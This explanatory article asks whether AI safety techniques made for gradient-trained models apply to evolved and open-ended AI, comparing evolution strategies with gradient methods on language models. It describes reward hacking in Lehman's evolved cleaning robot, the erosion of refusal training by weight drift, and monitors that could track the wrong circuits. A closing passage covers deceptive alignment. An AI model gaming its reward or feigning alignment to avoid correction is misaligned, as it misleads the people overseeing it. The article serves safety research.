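# Do safety methods built for gradient-trained AI apply to AI made by evolutionary and open-ended search?

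## Two ways of making AI, and what safety methods assume about the first

Evolutionary search is a family of methods for making AI systems in which a program produces many variants of a candidate, evaluates them, keeps or copies some, and starts again from the survivors. Nearly all of today's well-known AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, were instead trained by gradient descent, which calculates how each adjustable number inside a neural network affects an error score and moves all of those numbers a little to reduce it. Most AI safety techniques were developed for systems trained this way. How many of them still work on evolved systems is an open question, and it involves two differences that people tend to conflate. The first is that evolutionary search need not follow a gradient. The second is that some evolutionary searches have no fixed goal, though many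 have one as definite as any in machine learning.

### One step of each

A simple model might predict taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a number *a* and adding a number *b*. These two numbers are its parameters; a large language model has billions. If training starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the model predicts a fare of 3 euros for a 2 km ride. If the recorded ride cost 7 euros, the prediction is 4 euros too low. Squaring this error gives the loss, 16, which training tries to reduce.

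Gradient descent first computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Here the slopes are −16 for *a* and −8 for *b*, so raising either one lowers the loss, and a small change in *a* has twice the effect of the same change in *b*. Gradient descent then multiplies each slope by a fixed number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, *a* rises to 1.8 and *b* to 1.4, the prediction becomes 5 euros and the loss falls to 4. In a neural network, an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes by working backwards from the loss through every layer. Backpropagation needs the whole path from parameters to loss to be differentiable, meaning roughly that a tiny change in any parameter changes the loss by a tiny amount that calculus can compute.

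Evolutionary search does without the slopes. From the same starting point it makes, say, four random variants and scores each one:

| Random change to (*a*, *b*) | New (*a*, *b*) | Predicted fare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −0.2 | 1.5, 0.8 | 3.8 | 10.24 |
| −0.3, +0.6 | 0.7, 1.6 | 3.0 | 16.00 |
| +0.4, +0.5 | 1.4, 1.5 | 4.3 | 7.29 |
| −0.4, −0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 2.1 | 24.01 |

In the simplest version, the search keeps (1.4, 1.5), discards the rest and makes its next batch from the survivor. The score or test that decides survival is called the fitness, which here is the loss with its sign reversed. The procedure doesn't depend on the formula for the fare, so it would run unchanged if a program full of if-statements made the prediction, or if the score were a passenger's opinion.

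Evolution strategies (ES), a variety of evolutionary search that matters a good deal for language models, pick no single winner. They shift the original parameters towards the variants that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, write the step as

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

where θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of variants, εₙ for the random noise behind variant *n* (scaled by a factor σ before the program adds it to the parameters), Zₙ for that variant's score after rescaling the round's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α for the learning rate. Applied to the four variants above, with σ = 0.5 and α = 1, the step lands at about *a* = 1.72 and *b* = 1.21, and the loss drops to about 5.5. That is roughly the direction gradient descent took, although nobody calculated a slope. *Beyond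 the Best Guess* (2026) accordingly describes ES as approximating a gradient, so "no gradient", said of ES, means no *backpropagated* gradient.

One reason to give up backpropagation is that it can't compute a gradient for some goals. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes one such goal, which is to reward a model when its answer to a question agrees with its separate statement about whether it knew the answer. The two replies come from independent inputs, so standard backpropagation gives no gradient across them. A perturbed copy of the model can still respond to both inputs and be scored.

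### Open-ended search

Both steps needed a loss that someone had specified. Open-ended search instead aims to keep producing new and learnable things without a single stated goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition in common use, which calls a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer who watches them and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the product at time *T* after watching up to an earlier time *t*. The system is novel if, for every *t* and *T*, the product at some time T′ after *T* has a higher expected error, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if watching longer always lowers the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t′ falls between *t* and *T*.

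A television can illustrate why the definition needs both halves. An observer can learn the statistics of static, and after that nothing new appears. If a remote control keeps switching the set to unrelated random channels, the output is new again, but past channels no longer help the observer predict the next. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A stream of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which learns nothing from it.

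Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that those players could learn from. They also count AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, but only for about a month of training, after which its novelty levelled off. An open-ended system in this sense can still have a fixed goal and learn by gradient descent, as AlphaGo did when it was trained to win. For safety, it is more useful to ask whether a search's designer specified what the result should achieve than whether the search is open-ended.

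### Lacking a gradient and lacking an objective

The two differences vary independently. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, already defined open-ended search so as to include both evolutionary and gradient-based methods, and real systems exist for every combination:

| | Fixed objective for the run | No fixed objective for the run |
|---|---|---|
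| **Backpropagated gradient** | Reinforcement learning on the Qwen-2.5 language models | Petri Dish neural cellular automata |
| **No backpropagated gradient** | ES fine-tuning of the same Qwen-2.5 models | Novelty search for maze-navigating robots |

The left-hand column is nearly a controlled comparison. Qiu and colleagues trained the same language models on the same task by ES and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and here updates the model by backpropagation. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with ES and to 32.5% with the best reinforcement-learning run. An evolved system can therefore have a fully explicit objective.

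Novelty search uses neither a gradient nor an objective. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that it replaces the fitness function with a measure of difference, which is the average distance between a candidate's behaviour and that of its nearest neighbours, often including earlier candidates kept in an archive. In a maze, the search favours robots that end up somewhere new, whether or not they are closer to the exit. People still make the important decision of which features of behaviour count when measuring distance.

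Petri Dish neural cellular automata fit their cell less neatly. Several small neural networks share a grid and compete to occupy its squares, and each one regularly updates itself by gradient descent on a loss that falls as its territory grows. Every network therefore has an objective, but nobody has specified what the whole grid should turn into, and the best move for one network changes as its rivals learn. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) cites the system as evidence that ecological dynamics can emerge among agents that learn by gradient descent. But Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Many Worlds*, report that such grids often freeze, dissolve into noise or fall to a single network, because gradient descent tends to reinforce whatever pattern has become dominant. To counter this, they added an outer evolutionary loop that breeds a population of whole grids and favours the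 unusual ones, making a hybrid that uses gradient descent within each grid and selection among grids.

### What safety methods do, and what they take for granted

Alignment training changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding outputs that match human preferences and penalising those that do not. Oversight means judging whether an action is good or bad, both during training and afterwards. Since careful judgement takes a lot of resources, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, proposes monitoring in which a less resource-intensive system checks everything and passes only the suspicious cases on for full review. Interpretability research examines a model's internals. Its mechanistic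 branch tries to understand "the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities" (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

These methods tend to rest on four assumptions, which hold well enough for an ordinary language model that few people bother to state them.

- The system is differentiable. Alignment training has to turn a verdict on an output into changes to parameters, and it normally does so by backpropagation. A system whose working parts are lines of code has no slopes to follow.
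- Somebody has stated an objective. Much alignment research compares what the designer wanted with what the loss or reward measures, and then with what the model learned. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, likewise describe conventional safety work as assuming a fixed objective, along with a bounded task and a comparatively static model.
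- Training yields one product. Evaluators test a particular model, and interpretability researchers take a particular network apart. An evolutionary run may leave a whole archive of candidates, any of which could become a parent in the next round.
- Training ends before deployment. A test before release is informative about what people will use only while the system stays close to the version that the testers saw.

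The last of these assumptions is not strictly true even of ordinary language models, and it fits evolved AI less well. Developers keep fine-tuning language models after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the stages of development often overlap.

Google DeepMind's plan is unusual in stating that it depends on how people build AI. Google DeepMind assumes that the current paradigm will continue, and concedes that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate if another replaced it. But it defines the paradigm broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to exploit them, and finding better algorithms, along with the tools and surrounding software that turn a model into an agent. Evolutionary search could fit this definition, since it is a kind of search, and still break all four assumptions above. Whether a system fits the definition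 is therefore little guide to whether a safety method applies to it, and each method needs to be checked against what that system lacks.

### Where evolution enters an AI system

What a system lacks depends largely on which part of it evolved. In the case closest to ordinary practice, evolution sets the weights (parameters) of a neural network, as in the ES-tuned language models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) applies this approach to pretraining, the first stage of making a language model and the one that uses the most data, and finds that it requires very large populations. In both cases the result is a familiar kind of neural network, and only the training method is unusual.

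Evolution can also work on a network's architecture or on the rule by which a system learns. The result is an evolved learner, and some of its behaviour will come from learning after the evolutionary search has ended. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work, in which evolution could alter learning procedures as well as solutions. A recent example is *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving a learnable optimizer from scratch.

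A third possibility is to evolve the code or prompts around a gradient-trained model while leaving the model unchanged. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent from Python code wrapped around a frozen language model, one whose weights never change. In each round, the program draws a parent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to implement it. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

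In all of these, a developer decides what survives. This may not be true of populations of AI systems that copy and vary themselves in the open. In a 2026 abstract that appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry call this an "ecosystem" scenario. They contrast it with a "breeder" scenario, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction.

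Most evolving agents today resemble the Darwin Gödel Machine. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent system as one in which every node contains a language model, and Ren and colleagues describe modern agents as a foundation model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Developers train this core model by gradient descent, usually with some alignment training on top. Gao and colleagues add that fully autonomous self-evolution is still an aspiration. So in the most common kind of evolving agent, safety methods still have their original target, a gradient-trained model, and the uncertainty is about what the evolved scaffold adds to that model or undoes.

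### The evolved cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) grouped the accidents that machine learning might cause into five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They focused on reinforcement learning and supervised learning, but said that similar issues would probably arise for other kinds of AI. Lehman (2019) followed up on that remark in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* by imagining the same robot with a controller produced by evolution.

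The problem of negative side effects applies directly to evolved AI. If the fitness function rewards a robot for crossing the office and doesn't penalize it for breaking a vase, selection will keep robots that break vases. Lehman notes that researchers who evolve robots have seldom encountered this problem, because their simulated worlds tend to contain only walls and the objects needed for the task, with nothing valuable to break.

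Researchers working on evolutionary search were already familiar with reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, a robot that earns fitness for each mess it cleans can make messes to clean up. Experimenters usually patch the fitness function and try again. Because these failures happen before the final experiment begins, few are published, and Lehman suspects that this leads the field to underrate the problem.

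Scalable oversight concerns good measurements that are too slow or expensive to use all the time. Testing the carpet before and after every trial would be accurate but slow, while a quick human glance would favour robots that push dirt under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving a learning agent its true reward on only a small part of its experience, so that it learns when to ask for more. Lehman finds that this remedy may not transfer to evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning gives reward step by step, whereas fitness is usually one number for a candidate's entire trial, so there may be no obvious place to use an occasional true reward. Lehman's tentative workaround is a separate learned model that predicts a robot's fitness from its sensor readings and movements.

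Evolution makes safe exploration harder. Any robot that learns by trial and error may do damage while it learns, even with a perfect fitness function. An evolved robot can also become dangerous from one generation to the next, because a random mutation of a safe controller may not be safe. In some robotics tasks, most mutations produce degenerate behaviour.

The last problem is distributional shift, where a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. Experiments in evolutionary robotics often test a robot only in the situations in which it evolved, so its behaviour elsewhere is unknown. Lehman points out that evolution could continue as circumstances change. That would keep the controller up to date, but it would never stay the same long enough for anyone to certify it.

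He repeatedly discusses one remedy, interactive evolution, in which people choose the parents themselves. This restores the human judgement that a fixed fitness function removed from selection. But people tire of the work quickly, so the approach scales badly without learned models to choose in their place.

Lehman's mapping makes a good case that the problems also arise in evolutionary methods. But he argues from examples, and his robot has a fitness function that somebody wrote, so it is a case of evolution with an objective. He suggests that evolutionary methods might raise different safety concerns because of their "lack of formal gradient-following", or because some of them create AI through a "divergent creative process" without optimizing any explicit objective. He considers it unclear whether the long-term safety agendas popular in machine learning apply to AI produced by artificial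 life or open-ended evolution.

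## How evolutionary search changes a neural network, compared with gradient descent

Lehman suspects that evolved AI might raise its own safety concerns because evolution doesn't formally follow a gradient. This is easiest to examine when evolution only sets the weights of an ordinary neural network, since any difference must then come from how the search moved through the space of possible weights. Several proofs show that simple evolutionary searches follow a gradient on average, although the program never computes one. But when researchers fine-tuned the same language model with evolution and with gradient descent, the two methods produced very different weights.

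### Mutation and selection as noisy gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses one of the simplest ways to evolve a neural network, which uses a single network instead of a population. At each step the program adds a random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each parameter and recomputes the loss U. If the loss has fallen, the program keeps the mutated network. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise goes back to the old one. Selection gets stricter as β increases. At β = 0 the program keeps every mutation, and at β = ∞ it rejects every mutation that raises the loss.

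This rule leads downhill for a reason of symmetry. Every small mutation ε has an equally likely opposite, −ε, and if one of them raises the loss, the other lowers it by about the same amount. The program always accepts the downhill mutation but sometimes rejects the uphill one, and it rejects steep climbs more often than gentle ones. Over all possible mutations, the average movement comes to −(βσ²/2)∇U, where ∇U is the list of slopes that backpropagation would have computed. Whitelam and colleagues show that, as σ shrinks, the parameters x obey

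dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U(x) + ξ(t)

where t counts the mutations tried and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Without the noise this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, and averaging over many runs from the same starting point removes the noise.

In the taxi-fare model from the previous section, setting σ = 0.001 and β = 10 gives a learning rate of 0.000005, so the program would have to try about 10,000 mutations to match one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.05. Over those mutations, the noise would also push each parameter off course by about 0.1. Larger mutations would save time, but the symmetry argument holds only while mutations are small.

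Many evolutionary programs keep a mutation only if the loss doesn't rise, which is the case β = ∞. The network then moves on average by −(σ/√(2π))∇U/|∇U|. This step has the same direction as gradient descent, but its length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. It resembles clipped gradient descent, a common variant that limits the size of each step. Whitelam and colleagues still observed the correspondence in simulations with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

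A similar result holds for a program that tries many random changes and takes the best. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove that its step converges to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of data at each step. The proof needs a smooth loss, very small steps and unlimited tries. No real program has unlimited tries, and Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that in a network with more than about 100 parameters, random sampling has no realistic chance of coming within 30 degrees of the gradient. But with only 20 tries per step, they trained a 9,854-parameter network to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy in 800 steps, a modest score on an easy task but far above chance. They attribute this to how widely SGD's own steps scatter.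 With batches of four images, the most common angle between two SGD updates was about 80 degrees. Many directions are therefore good enough, so a random search doesn't need to find a single correct one.

### The gradient that evolution strategies estimate

Evolution strategies (ES) have a gradient built into their design, though it belongs to a slightly different goal. ES starts from the average reward of a whole cloud of perturbed networks:

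J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

Here θ is the centre of the cloud, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every parameter, and R is the reward. The same average can be written as an integral over all possible parameter settings x:

J(θ) = ∫ R(x) p(x; θ) dx

where p is the Gaussian density centred on θ. Moving θ slides the cloud but doesn't change the reward R(x) at any fixed point x. To find the slope of J, one therefore only has to differentiate the density, and for a Gaussian ∇p = p · (x − θ)/σ², which equals p · ε/σ. Substituting this into the integral gives

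∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε] ≈ (1/(Nσ)) Σ Rₙεₙ

The sum on the right uses only the N rewards and the noise that produced them. Normalising the rewards and absorbing 1/σ into the learning rate gives the update that Qiu and colleagues used on language models.

Because the derivation never differentiates R, the cloud has a usable slope even when the network has none. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* demonstrates this with a small language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers, so they can't change by the tiny amounts that calculus requires. With populations of up to about a million, ES reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional transformer trained by backpropagation (lower is better).

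How close this slope comes to the ordinary gradient depends on the width of the cloud, σ. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that with enough samples the ES estimate agrees with finite differences, the textbook method of nudging parameters and measuring how the reward changes. But more samples don't make the nudges smaller. If the reward is x³, its average over the cloud is x³ + 3σ²x, so even a perfect ES estimate of the slope is 3x² + 3σ², where the true slope is 3x². With d parameters, errors like this can add up to the order of σ²d, which goes to zero as d grows only if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* proves that ES converges to the true gradient in large models under that condition. If σ shrinks more slowly, the ES update can grow without limit even on some smooth, well-behaved functions.

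*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows the effect of a wide cloud of perturbed copies on toy landscapes with two parameters. One landscape was a hill with a small crater of zero fitness at its summit. Ordinary gradient-following climbed to the crater's rim. ES with wide noise centred its cloud inside the crater, because most of the copies then landed on the high ground around it. In another landscape, a band of zero fitness lay across a slope. Gradient-following stopped at the edge of the band, while ES crossed it because some copies had already landed on the far side.

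The crater matters for testing because, in the version of ES that Qiu and colleagues use, the program scores only the perturbed copies, but the developer keeps the unperturbed centre. The final network may never have been scored during training, and its developer can't infer its behaviour from the copies' rewards alone.

### Where the gradient picture fails

The proofs assume a fixed list of numerical parameters and a reward that depends only on those parameters. Many evolutionary systems break one of these conditions.

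The symmetry argument of Whitelam and colleagues fails for large mutations, because opposite mutations no longer have opposite effects. Evolution strategies (ES) with large noise still follow the slope of the reward averaged over that noise, but this slope may point away from the ordinary gradient. Recombination, which builds a child from parts of two parents, can produce a network that is far from either parent. Kucharavy and colleagues exclude it from their proof. They also found that when random changes improved a network, they tended to be at right angles to one another, and they argue that there is no general reason to expect a mixture of two good changes to be good.

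Changing a network's architecture alters the number of parameters, so there is no gradient to follow from the old network to the new one. Between such changes, mutations to the weights may still approximate gradient descent. Mutations to evolved programs, such as the Python code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, can't approximate it.

Novelty search has no fixed loss that the whole run descends, because a network's novelty score falls as the archive fills with similar behaviour, even if its parameters stay the same. Evolution strategies (ES) can still estimate the slope of the score at a given moment. Knowledge about gradient descent is therefore most likely to carry over when evolution changes a network's weights under a fixed reward.

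### Similar accuracy from very different weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested this favourable case by training the same language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, once with ES, using a population of 30, and once with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a widely used form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question, compares each score with the group's average, and backpropagates to make the better answers more probable. The study used 200 training examples for each of four tasks. In the table below, the accuracies come from training on each task separately, and the other rows come from training on the four tasks in sequence.

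| Measure | ES, 100 steps per task | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic (originally 20.5%) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics (originally 61.8%) | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Chemistry (originally 63.4%) | 68.1% | 74.9% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (originally 83.7%) | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| Length of the weight change after the first task | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Share of weights with almost no change | 2.1–3.8% | 87.7–88.0% |
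| General knowledge (MMLU) after all four tasks | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Instruction following (IFEval) after all four tasks | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

Measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new parameters, ES moved the model 87 times as far as GRPO. ES changed nearly every weight, while GRPO left about seven in eight almost unchanged. The directions of the two changes were also nearly at right angles. The comparison was unequal because ES used about 3.7 times as much computation. With 300 steps, ES scored highest on all four tasks but used about 11 times GRPO's computation.

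Hoy and colleagues found no loss barrier, meaning no region of bad performance, between the ES and GRPO solutions, although the two models are far apart. They mixed the final weights in proportions of 25, 50 and 75%, and each mixture's accuracy was close to or above the level expected from the two unmixed models. They also moved the original model's weights in the direction of each method's update. Accuracy rose quickly over a short distance in GRPO's direction and slowly over a long distance in the ES direction. Moving in the ES direction hurt performance on tests unrelated to the training about as much as moving in a random direction.

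How far a model's weights move during training is therefore a poor measure of how much it has learned, at least when comparing different training methods. If a developer used GRPO as the norm and flagged any fine-tuned model whose weights had moved unusually far, they would flag every ES model in this experiment.

### A random walk of predictable length

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance with a formula that doesn't mention the task. Suppose the scores in the ES update carried no information at all. The weighted average of the N noise vectors would still be a random vector, with variance 1/N in each parameter, so one step at learning rate α would have an expected squared length of α²d/N for d parameters. Independent random steps add up by their squares. After T steps, the expected squared distance from the start is

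E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²dT/N

For the first task α was 0.00075, d about 4 billion, T 100 and N 30, which gives a squared distance of 7,500 and a distance of 86.6. The same calculation works for the later tasks:

| Training so far | ES steps | Predicted distance | ES distance | GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| + Mathematics | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| + Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
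| + Reading | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Nearly all the movement was therefore drift, and random rewards would have moved the model about as far. In a longer test of 500 steps, the squared distance for Qwen grew 3.6% more slowly than the formula predicts, while for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model it grew 2.4% faster. The main exceptions were the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network and contain few parameters.

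If the reward rises steadily in one direction, Hoy and colleagues' equations limit the average useful movement to α per step, or 0.075 over 100 steps, about a thousandth of this drift. The useful movement can still matter because its steps keep pointing the same way, while random steps mostly cancel. Most directions in a large network's weight space also have little effect on any particular task. Gradient descent does not move along these flat directions because the slope is zero, but ES moves randomly along them.

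For a given amount of learning, the drift shrinks only if the program scores more perturbed networks, either by using a larger population or by taking more and smaller steps. This is because useful movement is proportional to αT, and the squared drift can be written as (αT)²d/(NT), where NT is the total number of perturbed networks scored. To reduce the drift on the first task to GRPO's distance of 1.00 by changing only the population, ES would need a population of about 225,000 instead of 30.

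### Whether ES makes models forget

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, concluded that all this movement in the weights makes a model lose abilities it already had. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning not used in the training. The score stayed stable under GRPO but fell by about 10% from its best level under ES, where it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off at around 200 steps.

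A random walk would produce this pattern, because it continues at the same rate whether or not there is anything left to learn. But Abdi and colleagues tracked forgetting in only one model and, as they acknowledge, on only one task. They also show that forgetting and distance grew together, but this does not establish that the distance caused the forgetting.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that it did. In their four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet abilities outside the training task mostly survived. They tested the three models trained on grade-school mathematics on five other tasks, counting a question as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct. By this measure, the average score rose under ES and fell under GRPO. Ba and colleagues suspect that the model in Abdi and colleagues'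 experiment had overfitted its small training set.

Ba and colleagues also tested which weight changes mattered by resetting the smallest ones to zero. Accuracy on the trained task held up until they had removed a large majority of the changes. The largest changes under ES were mainly in normalisation and attention layers, whereas GRPO's were in the layers that handle word input and output. Resetting small changes doesn't return a model to its original weights, however. In the smallest Qwen model, removing 92% of the changes still left the weights about 64% as far from the originals as they were after training.

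The disagreement is partly about which measure to use. Counting a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds can hide a fall in reliability. On single attempts, the largest of those three models got worse under ES on four of the five other tasks, though by no more than about one percentage point. Hoy and colleagues' results fall between the two positions. With 300 steps per task, ES clearly damaged earlier skills, while with 100 steps the Qwen model stayed fairly stable. But in a single run, their Llama model's Countdown score fell from 37.4% to 20.3% while it learned three more tasks under ES, whereas under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

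Hoy and colleagues also measured KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have shifted. Under ES, the average shift on tasks not currently being trained was 53% as large as the shift on the trained task, compared with 23% under GRPO. This difference is suggestive at best, because there were only three runs and the standard deviation for ES was 41 percentage points. Still, it qualifies an earlier result from Qiu and colleagues, who found smaller KL shifts under ES than under reinforcement learning when they trained models to answer concisely.

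ES can cause forgetting, but a large distance from the original weights doesn't by itself show that it has. Long runs on few examples look riskiest. Stopping when the reward levels off is an obvious precaution, because after that the run mostly adds drift.

### Whether drift wears away safety training

A model could also forget its safety training. If someone uses ES to improve the arithmetic of a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests, the reward doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses them. The title of *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) indicates that ordinary fine-tuning has a similar problem, so the question is whether ES makes it better or worse.

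Lehman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk using evolution strategies (ES), a conventional genetic algorithm and a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. When they added random noise to the weights of networks that walked equally well, the ES networks kept working much better than the others. Mutation alone can't explain this, because the genetic algorithm used the same kind of mutation. The difference is that ES seeks a high average score across many slightly mutated copies of a network, and that average is lower if small weight changes make the network fail.

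This robustness extends only to what the reward measures. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, σ was 0.0015, which puts each perturbed copy at a distance of about σ√d ≈ 95 from the centre. ES was therefore selecting weights whose arithmetic survived random movements of length 95, and the drift over the first task was 87. The trained skill had in effect been tested against that much drift at every step. The refusals had not. (The same σ is about 95 times 1/√d. The convergence theorem in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* is about how σ scales as models grow and can't classify a single model, but it offers no assurance that ES was following the ordinary gradient here.)

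There are also reasons to hope that refusals survive. Random drift isn't aimed at them, and Hoy and colleagues found that moving a given distance in the GRPO direction damaged general abilities more than moving the same distance in the ES direction. Refusal may also have some redundancy. *SafeEvo* (2026) traced refusal circuits, the sets of internal components that together produce a refusal, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during safety training by ordinary supervised learning. Several circuits could support refusal, and they shared only some of their components, so damage to one might leave others working. But the circuits also shifted gradually during training, so a monitor built around the components that mattered before fine-tuning could track the wrong ones afterwards.

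None of the three comparisons of ES with GRPO reports a test of refusals or other safety behaviour, so they don't show how the two methods differ in their effects on safety. Hoy and colleagues tested arithmetic, mathematics, chemistry, reading, general knowledge and instruction following. Abdi and colleagues tested mathematics and everyday reasoning, and Ba and colleagues tested mathematics, science, question answering and programming. ES did better than GRPO on instruction following, which is the closest of these to safety. But the instruction-following test, IFEval, checks such things as length and formatting, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully might also follow harmful ones.

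Since drift accounts for almost all the distance, a researcher could easily measure its effect on refusals without running ES, by adding random noise of about 0.0014 to every weight of a safety-trained model and counting refusals before and after. Testing the ES-trained model as well would show whether selection had any further effect. Both tests should repeat each dangerous request many times, because an average that looks good for a skill can be bad for a safeguard. A model that refuses 97% of the time has a 62% chance of complying at least once in 32 independent attempts.

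If refusals do erode, ES allows a simple remedy. Because its reward can be any number, a developer can include refusal tests in it, or subtract a penalty when the outputs shift too far from the original model's. Selection would then favour weights whose refusals also withstand noise, though this would protect only the behaviour that the tests cover.

### Which solutions each search tends to find

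A separate question from how an existing model drifts is which solution a search will reach when many fit the training data equally well. Large networks can memorise random labels, so fitting the data doesn't force them to learn the simple patterns they usually learn. Many researchers have looked to SGD itself to explain why they learn these patterns, and some AI safety arguments also rely on the kinds of solutions SGD tends to find.

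*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares SGD with an undirected search. Such a search would repeatedly draw all of a network's weights at random and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly. The networks kept would show which solutions are common among all possible weights. Mingard and colleagues wanted to know whether SGD finds the same solutions with the same frequency.

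They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a fixed set of test examples. For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points and counted how often each function appeared. Randomly drawn networks would almost never fit the training data, so they estimated the results of random drawing with Gaussian processes, a statistical model that random networks approach as they become very wide. The data included images of digits and clothing, film reviews, and radar signals, always with two classes.

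The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. Among functions that fit the training data, the probability under random drawing varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The few most probable functions were simple and made few errors, and SGD kept finding the same ones. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD finds simple solutions mainly because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. The choice of optimiser and the batch size had smaller but measurable effects.

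Evolved weights seem likely to share this preference, since evolutionary search combines random variation with something close to gradient descent. There is a direct mathematical link for the mutate-and-accept search of Whitelam and colleagues. Its noise and downhill movement are balanced so that, after a long enough run, it visits each setting of the weights with probability proportional to e^(−βU). *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that noisy gradient descent of this type, when the noise has the right strength, samples from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. Sampling this way is a softened version of drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit. Real evolutionary runs select more strictly and stop much sooner, so the link is only suggestive for them. Mingard and colleagues didn't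 test ES or any other evolutionary method.

The same counting argument may apply when a genome describes a body, a circuit or a program instead of listing weights. Mutation produces a form more often if many genomes lead to it, and selection can only choose among forms that have appeared. If the encoding gives simple, regular forms many genomes each, evolution will tend to find them even when fitness doesn't reward simplicity.

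Whether a safety argument about SGD also applies to evolved networks depends on which property of SGD it uses. In deceptive alignment, a system with a goal other than the intended one behaves well during training so that it will be kept. Some arguments hold that this is likely because training prefers simple functions, and others hold that it is unlikely for the same reason. If that preference comes from the way weights map to functions, both kinds of argument should apply about equally to evolved weights in the same architecture.

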